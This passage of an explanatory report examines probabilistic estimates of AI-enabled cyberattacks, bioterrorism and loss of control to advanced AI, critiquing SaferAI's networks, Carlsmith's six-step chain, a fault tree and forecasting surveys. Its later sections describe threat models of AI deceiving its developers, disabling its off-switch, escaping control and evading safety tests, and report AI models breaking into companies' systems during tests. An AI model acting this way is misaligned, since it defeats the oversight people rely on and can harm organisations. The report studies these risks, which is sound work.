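In SaferAI's network, by contrast, the benchmark score is a starting node, with no arrow leading into it. Entering a score selects the expert estimates for that score, and the simulation multiplies them. Nobody estimates how probable the score would have been under rival hypotheses, so there is no likelihood with which to apply Bayes' rule. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as working out the chance of success at one stage from success at another.

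The result is a carefully built prior. It represents what a group of experts believed in 2025 about attackers with a given kind of AI. A posterior would require conditioning on observed data, such as a count of real attacks or the result of a trial.

SaferAI's published models do not revise their estimates using observed evidence. Jackson and colleagues explain how to do this, but they use their phishing network only as an illustration, not to revise an estimate. The estimates of booster failures and reactor meltdowns earlier in this report were Bayesian in the fuller sense because they combined a prior with a record of failures.

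Jackson and colleagues suggest giving each expert's estimate the weight of an imaginary sample. Suppose an expert expects 30% of people to click on AI-written emails, and gives this estimate the weight of 20 emails. The prior is then Beta(6, 14), where the parameters represent 6 clicks and 14 emails without a click. If a trial of 100 emails gets 54 clicks, the posterior is Beta(60, 60). Its mean is 50%, much closer to the trial's 54% than to the expert's 30%.

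Counts of attacks could do the same for the frequency of attacks. In the made-up ransomware example, AI raised the number of successful attacks from 50 to 120 a year. Suppose that the experts were quite unsure about the 120, so that their forecast is equivalent to having seen 4 attacks in a thirtieth of a year, or Gamma(4, 1/30). If 60 attacks then come to light in the first year, the posterior mean is

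(4 + 60) / (1/30 + 1) = 62 attacks a year

That would be bad news for the forecast. But if victims report only half of all attacks, the year counts as only half a year, as it would with a monitor that misses half of all events, and the estimate is

(4 + 60) / (1/30 + 1/2) = 120 attacks a year

The same 60 reports can refute the forecast or agree with it exactly, depending on how many victims stay silent.

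Attributing the attacks to AI is harder still. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022, nearly halfway through those five years, so the increase is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

Murray and colleagues say it would count against their approach if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stayed flat. They would then review the model's estimates. Jackson and colleagues propose a similar check, giving a network the data available before a real campaign, such as the extortion of the 17 organisations, to see whether it would have predicted the campaign.

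There seems to be no published comparison of SaferAI's forecasts with observed attacks. The closest thing is a check on an older forecast, a 2022 study mentioned by Jackson and colleagues. In that study, AI matched human experts at phishing only under optimistic assumptions about its progress, but it did match them in the 2024 experiment. This is one result about one stage of an attack, but it suggests that cautious forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low.

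### Thin evidence and shared sources

Two of the nine scenarios begin with phishing, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. Experts therefore had to guess how a model that can solve a coding puzzle would perform at other tasks. Murray and colleagues agree that this is a serious limitation. They say that trials comparing attackers with and without AI would be better evidence, but that such trials are expensive, impossible for attacks by state spies, and informative only about existing models.

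How much an analyst can learn from a test depends on how often a harmless model would pass it. In the small network, only 20% of models below expert level passed. If 60% of them did, a pass would raise the risk of a click from 13.1% to 15.6%, instead of 23.0%. SaferAI's experts in effect made this judgement in their heads, and their estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench's realism may explain the steeper rise, or its chosen tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty.

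A panel of nine also contains fewer than nine independent opinions if its members read the same reports. Under the formula used for related test runs, nine experts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent experts. Five characters played by one language model probably have a much higher correlation, and at 0.9 they would count as 1.1. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and suspect that the characters were too similar.

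The published studies also overlap. Fred Heiding, the first author of the phishing experiment that supplied the 54%, also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report. Much of the remaining data comes from security companies, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Both research teams recommend combining several kinds of source, but this helps only if the sources don't repeat the same evidence.

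### Stages that depend on each other

As with the backup generators at Fukushima, multiplying the probabilities for each stage gives too low an estimate if a common cause affects them all. Suppose that half of all gangs are skilled and have an 80% chance of success at each of five stages, while the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying five of these gives 3.1%. The true success rate is the average of 0.8^5 and 0.2^5, or 16.4%, which is about five times higher.

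Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by rightly asking for the chance of success at each stage *given* success at the one before. In the example, the correct answers rise from 50% at the first stage to 80% at the fifth, because most of the gangs that get that far are skilled. The product of the five answers is 16.4%. But the experts still have to allow for the rising share of skilled gangs themselves, which is the hardest part. Anyone who pictures an average gang at every stage will answer 50% each time, which gives a product of about 3%, too low by a factor of five.

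The other factors depend on each other too. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals will take it up. If losses rise, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will run out. SaferAI's formula includes none of these reactions unless the experts happen to allow for them. Its models also hold defences constant, although AI helps defenders as well. In the phishing experiment, a language model detected 97% of the phishing emails with no false alarms.

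SaferAI's researchers accept that leaving out the links between factors is probably the biggest weakness of the current models. Statistical tools can link the factors, but they need further numbers that only the same experts could supply, and poor guesses about the links might make the models less accurate than leaving them out.

In 2026 discussions of the method, critics proposed, more radically, describing a new AI model to the experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it will do in a year. Experts who answer this question can allow for rising profits, better defences and government action together, whereas a chain of narrow questions may leave out the most important factors.

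SaferAI's researchers give three reasons for splitting a broad question into narrower ones. Experts told them that narrow questions were easier to answer, and some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that splitting up questions improved estimates. With a broad question, each expert may be imagining a different scenario. And a company could not tell from a single total which stage of an attack to defend against.

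The last of these reasons is the strongest, but it only supports modelling the stages and doesn't show that the model's total can be trusted. If experts agree about every stage and still disagree about the yearly damage, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, which SaferAI decided for them. Asking experts about both the stages and the yearly damage would expose such disagreements. SaferAI would like to do this, but has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

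All nine scenarios also begin with a human attacker, so they leave out events like those of 2026, when AI models broke into companies' systems during tests though no one had told them to attack a real target. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats need a different approach.

### Bioterrorism, where the baseline is a guess too

The same method is less reliable when there are no recorded cases of the harm, even without AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus.

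Righetti begins by supposing that a trial showed AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI could also help plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of experts. The model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. It also includes a sixth quantity, the number of deaths.

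| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% interval | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

These figures apply if nobody adds new safeguards. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

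Righetti describes the central figures as expected deaths, but they are medians of a very skewed distribution. The expected number is the mean, which is higher. A log-normal curve fitted to the interval of 1,200 to 305,000 has a mean of about 79,000, more than five times the 14,000 in the table. Averaging over the uncertainty also raises the predictive probability of an epidemic with such AI, from 1% to about 3% a year. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the averages.

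Righetti and the reviewers filled in the same model and had read the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. The least certain input is probably the share of people who would try. Righetti estimates that 3 in 100 million science and engineering graduates would try each year without AI, and twice as many with it. The model includes about 20 million such graduates. Even if all of them had the necessary skill, they would make fewer than one attempt a year at the lower rate, so there are almost no attempts to count.

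Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. By the Rule of Three, 30 years without such an epidemic rule out only risks above 10% a year. A year of cybercrime reports could show that a forecast of ransomware attacks was wrong, but about 350 years without an epidemic would be needed to favour Righetti's lower figure over the higher one by 20 to 1.

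The kind of trial Righetti describes could directly measure one of the six quantities, the share of people who can make a virus with AI's help, but the share who would want to make one would still be a guess.

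## Loss of control to advanced AI

No AI system has taken power from humanity, and researchers do not agree on which past events resemble a takeover. People who worry about it often cite early humans, whose spread drove many large mammals to extinction. Sceptics point out that the world usually changes slowly. Without a record or an agreed reference class, estimates depend almost entirely on judgement.

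The usual worry is about AI systems that make plans to achieve goals their developers did not intend. Such a system could try to gain power because power helps with almost any goal. To estimate the risk, researchers have asked when AI capable of this might exist, and how likely it would then be to end human control.

### A prior for the arrival of general AI

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The report defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began with a conference at Dartmouth, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

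Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the 64 years without AGI between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule assigns a 50% chance to the first year, so in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson's replacement for the rule has four adjustable inputs and also lowers the estimate for nuclear war.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. To estimate it, Davidson looked at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. These suggested a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and Davidson chose 1 in 300.

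Another input is the number of virtual successes, the imaginary events in the prior, which determines how fast the estimate falls. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a first-year chance of 1 in 100. After 100 years of failure, it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one, which makes the prior Beta(1, 299). After N years of failure, the chance of AGI within the next t years is then

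t / (299 + N + t)

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, this comes to 16/379, or 4%.

The start date matters less than the definition of a trial. Davidson's central estimate gives 85% weight to a start date of 1956 and 15% to 2000. A trial can be a calendar year, or it can be a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. If total researcher-years grow by 11% in a year, that year counts as about ten trials. Davidson expected both quantities to grow fast, so the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

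The final estimate is a weighted average of these versions and the possibility that AGI is impossible, with the weights updated to reflect the failure to build AGI so far.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

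The failure to build AGI so far does little to narrow this range. Assuming one virtual success and research that began in 1956, the probability of 64 years without AGI is 94% if the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 1,000, and 61% if it is 1 in 100, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Anyone who thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely must therefore have thought so before the research began, or know something that the person in isolation does not.

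### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 knew much more than that person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, the same chance Davidson's prior gives for 2100. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

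The survey's definition of AGI differs from Davidson's. It requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but allows it to cost up to five times as much as a human. That is probably easier to achieve than Davidson's AGI, but the difference is unlikely to explain a gap of sixty years.

The panel may still have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

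The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AGI much sooner. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

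Under the calendar-year version of Davidson's prior, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1 in 370 after 70 years without it. Raising that to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of about 370, which is very strong evidence. But the prior describes a person in isolation, who has missed a great deal of evidence, including that AI now speeds up AI research far more than it did for most of those 70 years. It is harder to estimate how long this stage lasts. The chance of AGI in the coming year would be about one half if AI typically spent two years in this stage before becoming AGI, and about one tenth if it typically spent ten.

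Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

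They then kept only the model's simulated histories that matched the speed-up, which applies Bayes' rule by simulation. The median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. This treats the speed-up as known, but METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose, for illustration, that METR's method had a 70% chance of producing such a high estimate if the speed-up was real, and a 15% chance if it was not. Someone who trusted the old model would then raise its 4% probability of a real speed-up to only 16%.

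Lifland and colleagues did not much trust the old model and looked for reasons it had been wrong. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because several use data from Anthropic.

A rational forecaster can make large revisions like this one. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that Lifland and a colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A forecaster whose dates always moved in the same direction would be more suspect, because anyone who can predict their next revision should make it now.

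### Carlsmith's six steps

AGI could arrive without causing a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the path from AGI to catastrophe into six steps. It assigns each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones, then multiplies these probabilities to estimate the chance of the whole path by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
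| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
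| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt the third, fourth and fifth steps. At the third, ordinary testing might reveal most problems, and a system would need a particular set of motives to hide them. At the fourth, the world would probably have had warnings from smaller failures and might have acted on them. At the fifth, a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which falls far short of losing control of the planet.

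By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, is enough to double the total.

The forecasts of late 2026 bear most directly on the first step. Even if such AI were certain to arrive by 2070, raising that step from 65% to 100% would increase Carlsmith's original estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%. But an early arrival also affects later steps. Carlsmith was optimistic about the third step partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the AI arrives in 2027, most of that time is gone. Raising the third step from 40% to 60% as well would bring the total to 11.9%.

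### Whether a long chain gives too low an answer

People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives 90% to each of ten steps that are all in fact certain, then multiplies them, will get about 35%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith lists it among the possible biases in the estimate.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, close to the original result. The agreement is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith already had the six-step answer in mind and was trying to be consistent. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to go wrong. That is true, so long and short chains can both bias the estimate.

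*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a different objection. Carlsmith asks what must happen for catastrophe to occur, and the reviewer thinks this framing pushes risk estimates down. The reviewer would rather ask what must happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. To illustrate the possible effect, suppose safety requires four things: a method for controlling advanced AI, its adoption by the leading companies, its adoption by everyone else, and enough time to do all this. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones, gets a 41% chance of safety and a 59% chance of failure.

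Those numbers are invented, and failure to reach a safe state need not mean catastrophe by 2070. Still, an analyst who gives each step a similarly moderate probability can arrive at 5% or 59%, depending on which outcome they break into steps. Carlsmith also gave a version in terms of survival, but it only negates the same six premises, so it does not answer the reviewer's complaint.

A commenter on the *Draft report* objected that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith had the opposite instinct, because the scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future have usually been wrong. Both arguments are about the prior. They differ over which outcome is the default and which needs evidence, and no count of past cases can decide between them.

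The steps are also related. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which accounts for this in principle, but in practice people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The experts who had to picture the gangs that survive each stage of a cyberattack had the same difficulty. In a world that has reached the fifth step, developers have released dangerous systems, ignored the warnings and let the systems do a trillion dollars of damage. That world is probably worse than average at correcting its mistakes. If the right figure for the fifth step is 60% instead of 40%, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.7%.

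Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, for example if someone builds such a system out of curiosity and not for profit. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this. Low and high values for all the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood.

### A network and a fault tree

Two later models replace the single chain with a more detailed structure. One is a Bayesian network built by a specialist in modelling difficult inferences who is not an AI expert. Its inputs include whether AGI is affordable, whether a workable design exists, and whether surrounding systems are connected enough for an AI to do catastrophic harm through them. It gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100.

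The main advantage of a network is that it can represent a shared cause. In this network, people who do not understand the system in which they install an AI are more likely both to give it the wrong goals and to lose control of it. If there is a workable design, the model gives a 68% chance of wrong goals and a 68% chance of escape from control. Allowing for the shared cause raises the chance of both only slightly, from 46.2% if they are treated as independent to 47.2%.

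The inputs matter much more. The network uses a 65% chance from earlier reports that AGI is affordable by 2070, and another 65% from Carlsmith for a workable design. But Carlsmith's 65% is already the chance that AGI is both possible and affordable, so the network counts largely the same uncertainty twice. By hand calculation, removing one of the two raises the result from 1.6% to 2.4%.

The builder guessed a 20% chance that the surrounding systems are vulnerable, and considered values up to 50% plausible. Changing this input to 50% as well brings the total to 6.1%, slightly above Carlsmith's original figure. Most of the apparent disagreement between the network and the chain comes from these two inputs.

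The network assumes an 80% chance that people will want to use a dangerous system if they cannot see the danger, and a 1% chance if they can see that it has the wrong goals and can escape control. The risk by 2070 would be about 0.2% if they could always see the danger, and 2.9% if they never could. This is another reason to care whether safety tests work on models that recognise they are being tested.

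The other model, from June 2026, is a fault tree, the kind of diagram that engineers use in probabilistic risk assessment. It has six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers or disables its off-switch, and each has to get past two or three barriers. For deception, the central values are

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

where 20% is the chance that the threat arises by 2070 and the other numbers are the chances that each barrier fails. The six paths add up to about 12.4%. After 1,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, the median was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

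That interval is far too narrow. The simulation draws every input independently, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel a low value for another. But someone who is too optimistic about one barrier is probably too optimistic about the rest. Setting all the inputs to their lowest values gives 4%, and using their highest values gives 30%.

The barriers can also fail together, as the diesel generators did at Fukushima. An AI that can fool the people who train it may well fool the people who monitor it. If a deceptive AI that got past the strongest barrier always got past the other two, the probability of that path would rise from 2.7% to 9%, and the total probability to about 19%.

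None of the inputs is a measured failure rate. The builders took many of them from expert estimates, so the agreement they report between their result and those estimates was almost inevitable. For example, Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment helps to set the chance that alignment techniques fail. For many other barriers, the builders found no direct figure and inferred one from a report's general tone.

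They also report an average severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and conclude that safeguards would limit the harm in most cases. The 1.85 is a mistake, because their formula multiplies the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, even though the figure is meant to assume that control has been lost. Removing that factor gives about 14, which is above the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds up six consequences as if they were separate.

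| Model | Event by 2070 | Probability | Where the inputs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 5%, later over 10% | Carlsmith's judgement |
| Bayesian network | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 1.7% | Carlsmith, other forecasts and the builder's guesses |
| Fault tree | Loss of control, including through misuse | 12.8% | Carlsmith, expert surveys and inferences from policy reports |

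The fault tree should give the highest figure, since humans could lose control temporarily without a permanent catastrophe, and misuse adds about 2.5 percentage points. But two of the models borrow from the first, so the three results are not independent, and all of them would change if Carlsmith had been badly wrong.

### The same evidence for a sceptic and a worrier

Evidence should in principle bring people with different priors closer together, but they may need a lot of it. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and a worried person gives it 20%. Both then learn something they agree is three times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

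The sceptic's odds go from 1 to 999 to 3 to 999, or 0.3%

The worried person's odds go from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or 43%

Both have tripled their odds, as Bayes' rule requires. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 43, but their odds still differ by a factor of 250.

Five independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to 19.6%, almost where the worried person's estimate began. The worried person's estimate would by then be 98%. A single dramatic event could shift both estimates as much, but the most informative one, the catastrophe itself, would come too late to be useful.

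People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies during tests. A worried person could reasonably count this as evidence that developers cannot control what they build. A sceptic could answer that such failures were always likely in early systems, and that the companies found and disclosed them. Carlsmith expected a good number of warnings even in worlds that avoid disaster, so the break-ins alone may be only weak evidence for either side. How companies and governments respond would be better evidence about the fourth and fifth steps of the chain.

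### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could reduce a disagreement of this size. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

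Sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

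| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, published in March 2024, concludes that neither side moved much towards the other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the collaboration.

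Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the cause of their disagreement. The organisers therefore asked the participants to find cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals, would find that AI could operate on its own in the outside world and resist attempts to shut it down. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

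They also described a fairly informative question. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks some finding has a 20% chance of occurring. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.4% if it occurs and fall to 0.4% if it does not. The finding has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, close to the one in the example above, which helps explain why answers of this kind would leave most of the disagreement in place.

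Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. Updating on peers' views can be sensible, because a trusted colleague may have seen new evidence. But it can also mislead, because if ten people each raise their estimate in response to the other nine, they have added no evidence about AI.

The two groups' forecasts were closer for the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, and about whether AI would cause extinction or lesser harms. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would tend to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

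The disagreement about speed may have shrunk since then. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, although these were different panels and the experts were not chosen for being concerned. If AI capable of taking control arrives within a few years, sceptics will have to base their low estimates on the other points, which are harder to settle in advance.

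A difference in method underlay these points. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments can predict the future. Carlsmith's chain is an argument of this kind, so refining it further is unlikely to persuade the sceptics.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. An AI takeover has no suitable reference class and no comparable theory, so the published probabilities are personal judgements that look more exact than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that success at forecasting ordinary political events carries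 over to events like an AI takeover.

Nobody has shown these forecasts to be accurate, and it would be hard to do so. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. That outcome has a probability of 37% if the forecaster is right and 90% if the true chances are ten times lower. It would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, and no one has 100 settled questions about threats to humanity's survival.

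One alternative is to state a range and look for policies that make sense throughout it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The medians in the 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%, are far apart, but some policy questions have the same answer anywhere between them. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk by a tenth, and a government thinks its cost worth paying for any reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 in the chance of catastrophe. At 0.12% the rule reduces that chance by about 1 in 8,000, and at 20% by 1 in 50. The rule is worth adopting in either case, so the government does not have to decide which estimate is right.

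A long pause in AI development would cost much more. If the pause would halve the risk, and the government would accept that cost only to reduce the risk by at least one percentage point, then the pause is justified only if the risk is at least 2%. It would be justified at Carlsmith's estimate of 5% but not at the network's 1.7%. The range from 0.12% to 20% includes values on both sides of 2%, so it doesn't settle whether to pause.

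The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the government has to decide anyway. Carlsmith writes that people's actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if they make no explicit forecast. In the example, a government that rejects the pause acts as though the risk is below 2%, even if its documents never state that number. The reply correctly shows that the decision depends on whether the risk is above or below some threshold, but it does not make anyone's estimate of the risk more reliable. The effect of a pause is also as much a guess as the risk.

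Stating the number has a practical benefit because other people can then criticize it. The faults in the network and the fault tree are easy to find because their builders published every input. Someone who says only that the risk is "significant" gives critics nothing to check. But officials may quote 12.8% without looking at how the builders reached it.

The fault tree paper compares its 12.8% with a risk of one in a million, which American and Canadian agencies often treat as negligible, and calls for binding treaties on the computing power used for AI. By that standard the exact figure hardly matters, because even the sceptics' 0.12% is 1,200 times the threshold. But the threshold comes from guidance on contaminated land. Exceeding it is a reason to take a risk seriously, though it doesn't establish how much a government should give up to reduce that risk.

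Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on course to align it with human intentions. They give no probability of extinction to support this, but their timing forecast can be tested early, since it should be clear by the end of 2027 whether such a researcher exists. If it does not, that will be weak evidence against the forecast. For example, someone who gave the researcher a 60% chance of arriving by then would have given a 40% chance to it not arriving, while someone who almost ruled it out would have given nearly 100%, so the likelihood ratio would be about 2.5 in favor of the second view.

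If the automated researcher is built, the evidence about timing will be overwhelming, but most of the steps in Carlsmith's argument will still be unresolved. Governments would then have much less time to judge whether the system's goals are safe, which is why Lifland and colleagues want the pause to happen before then.
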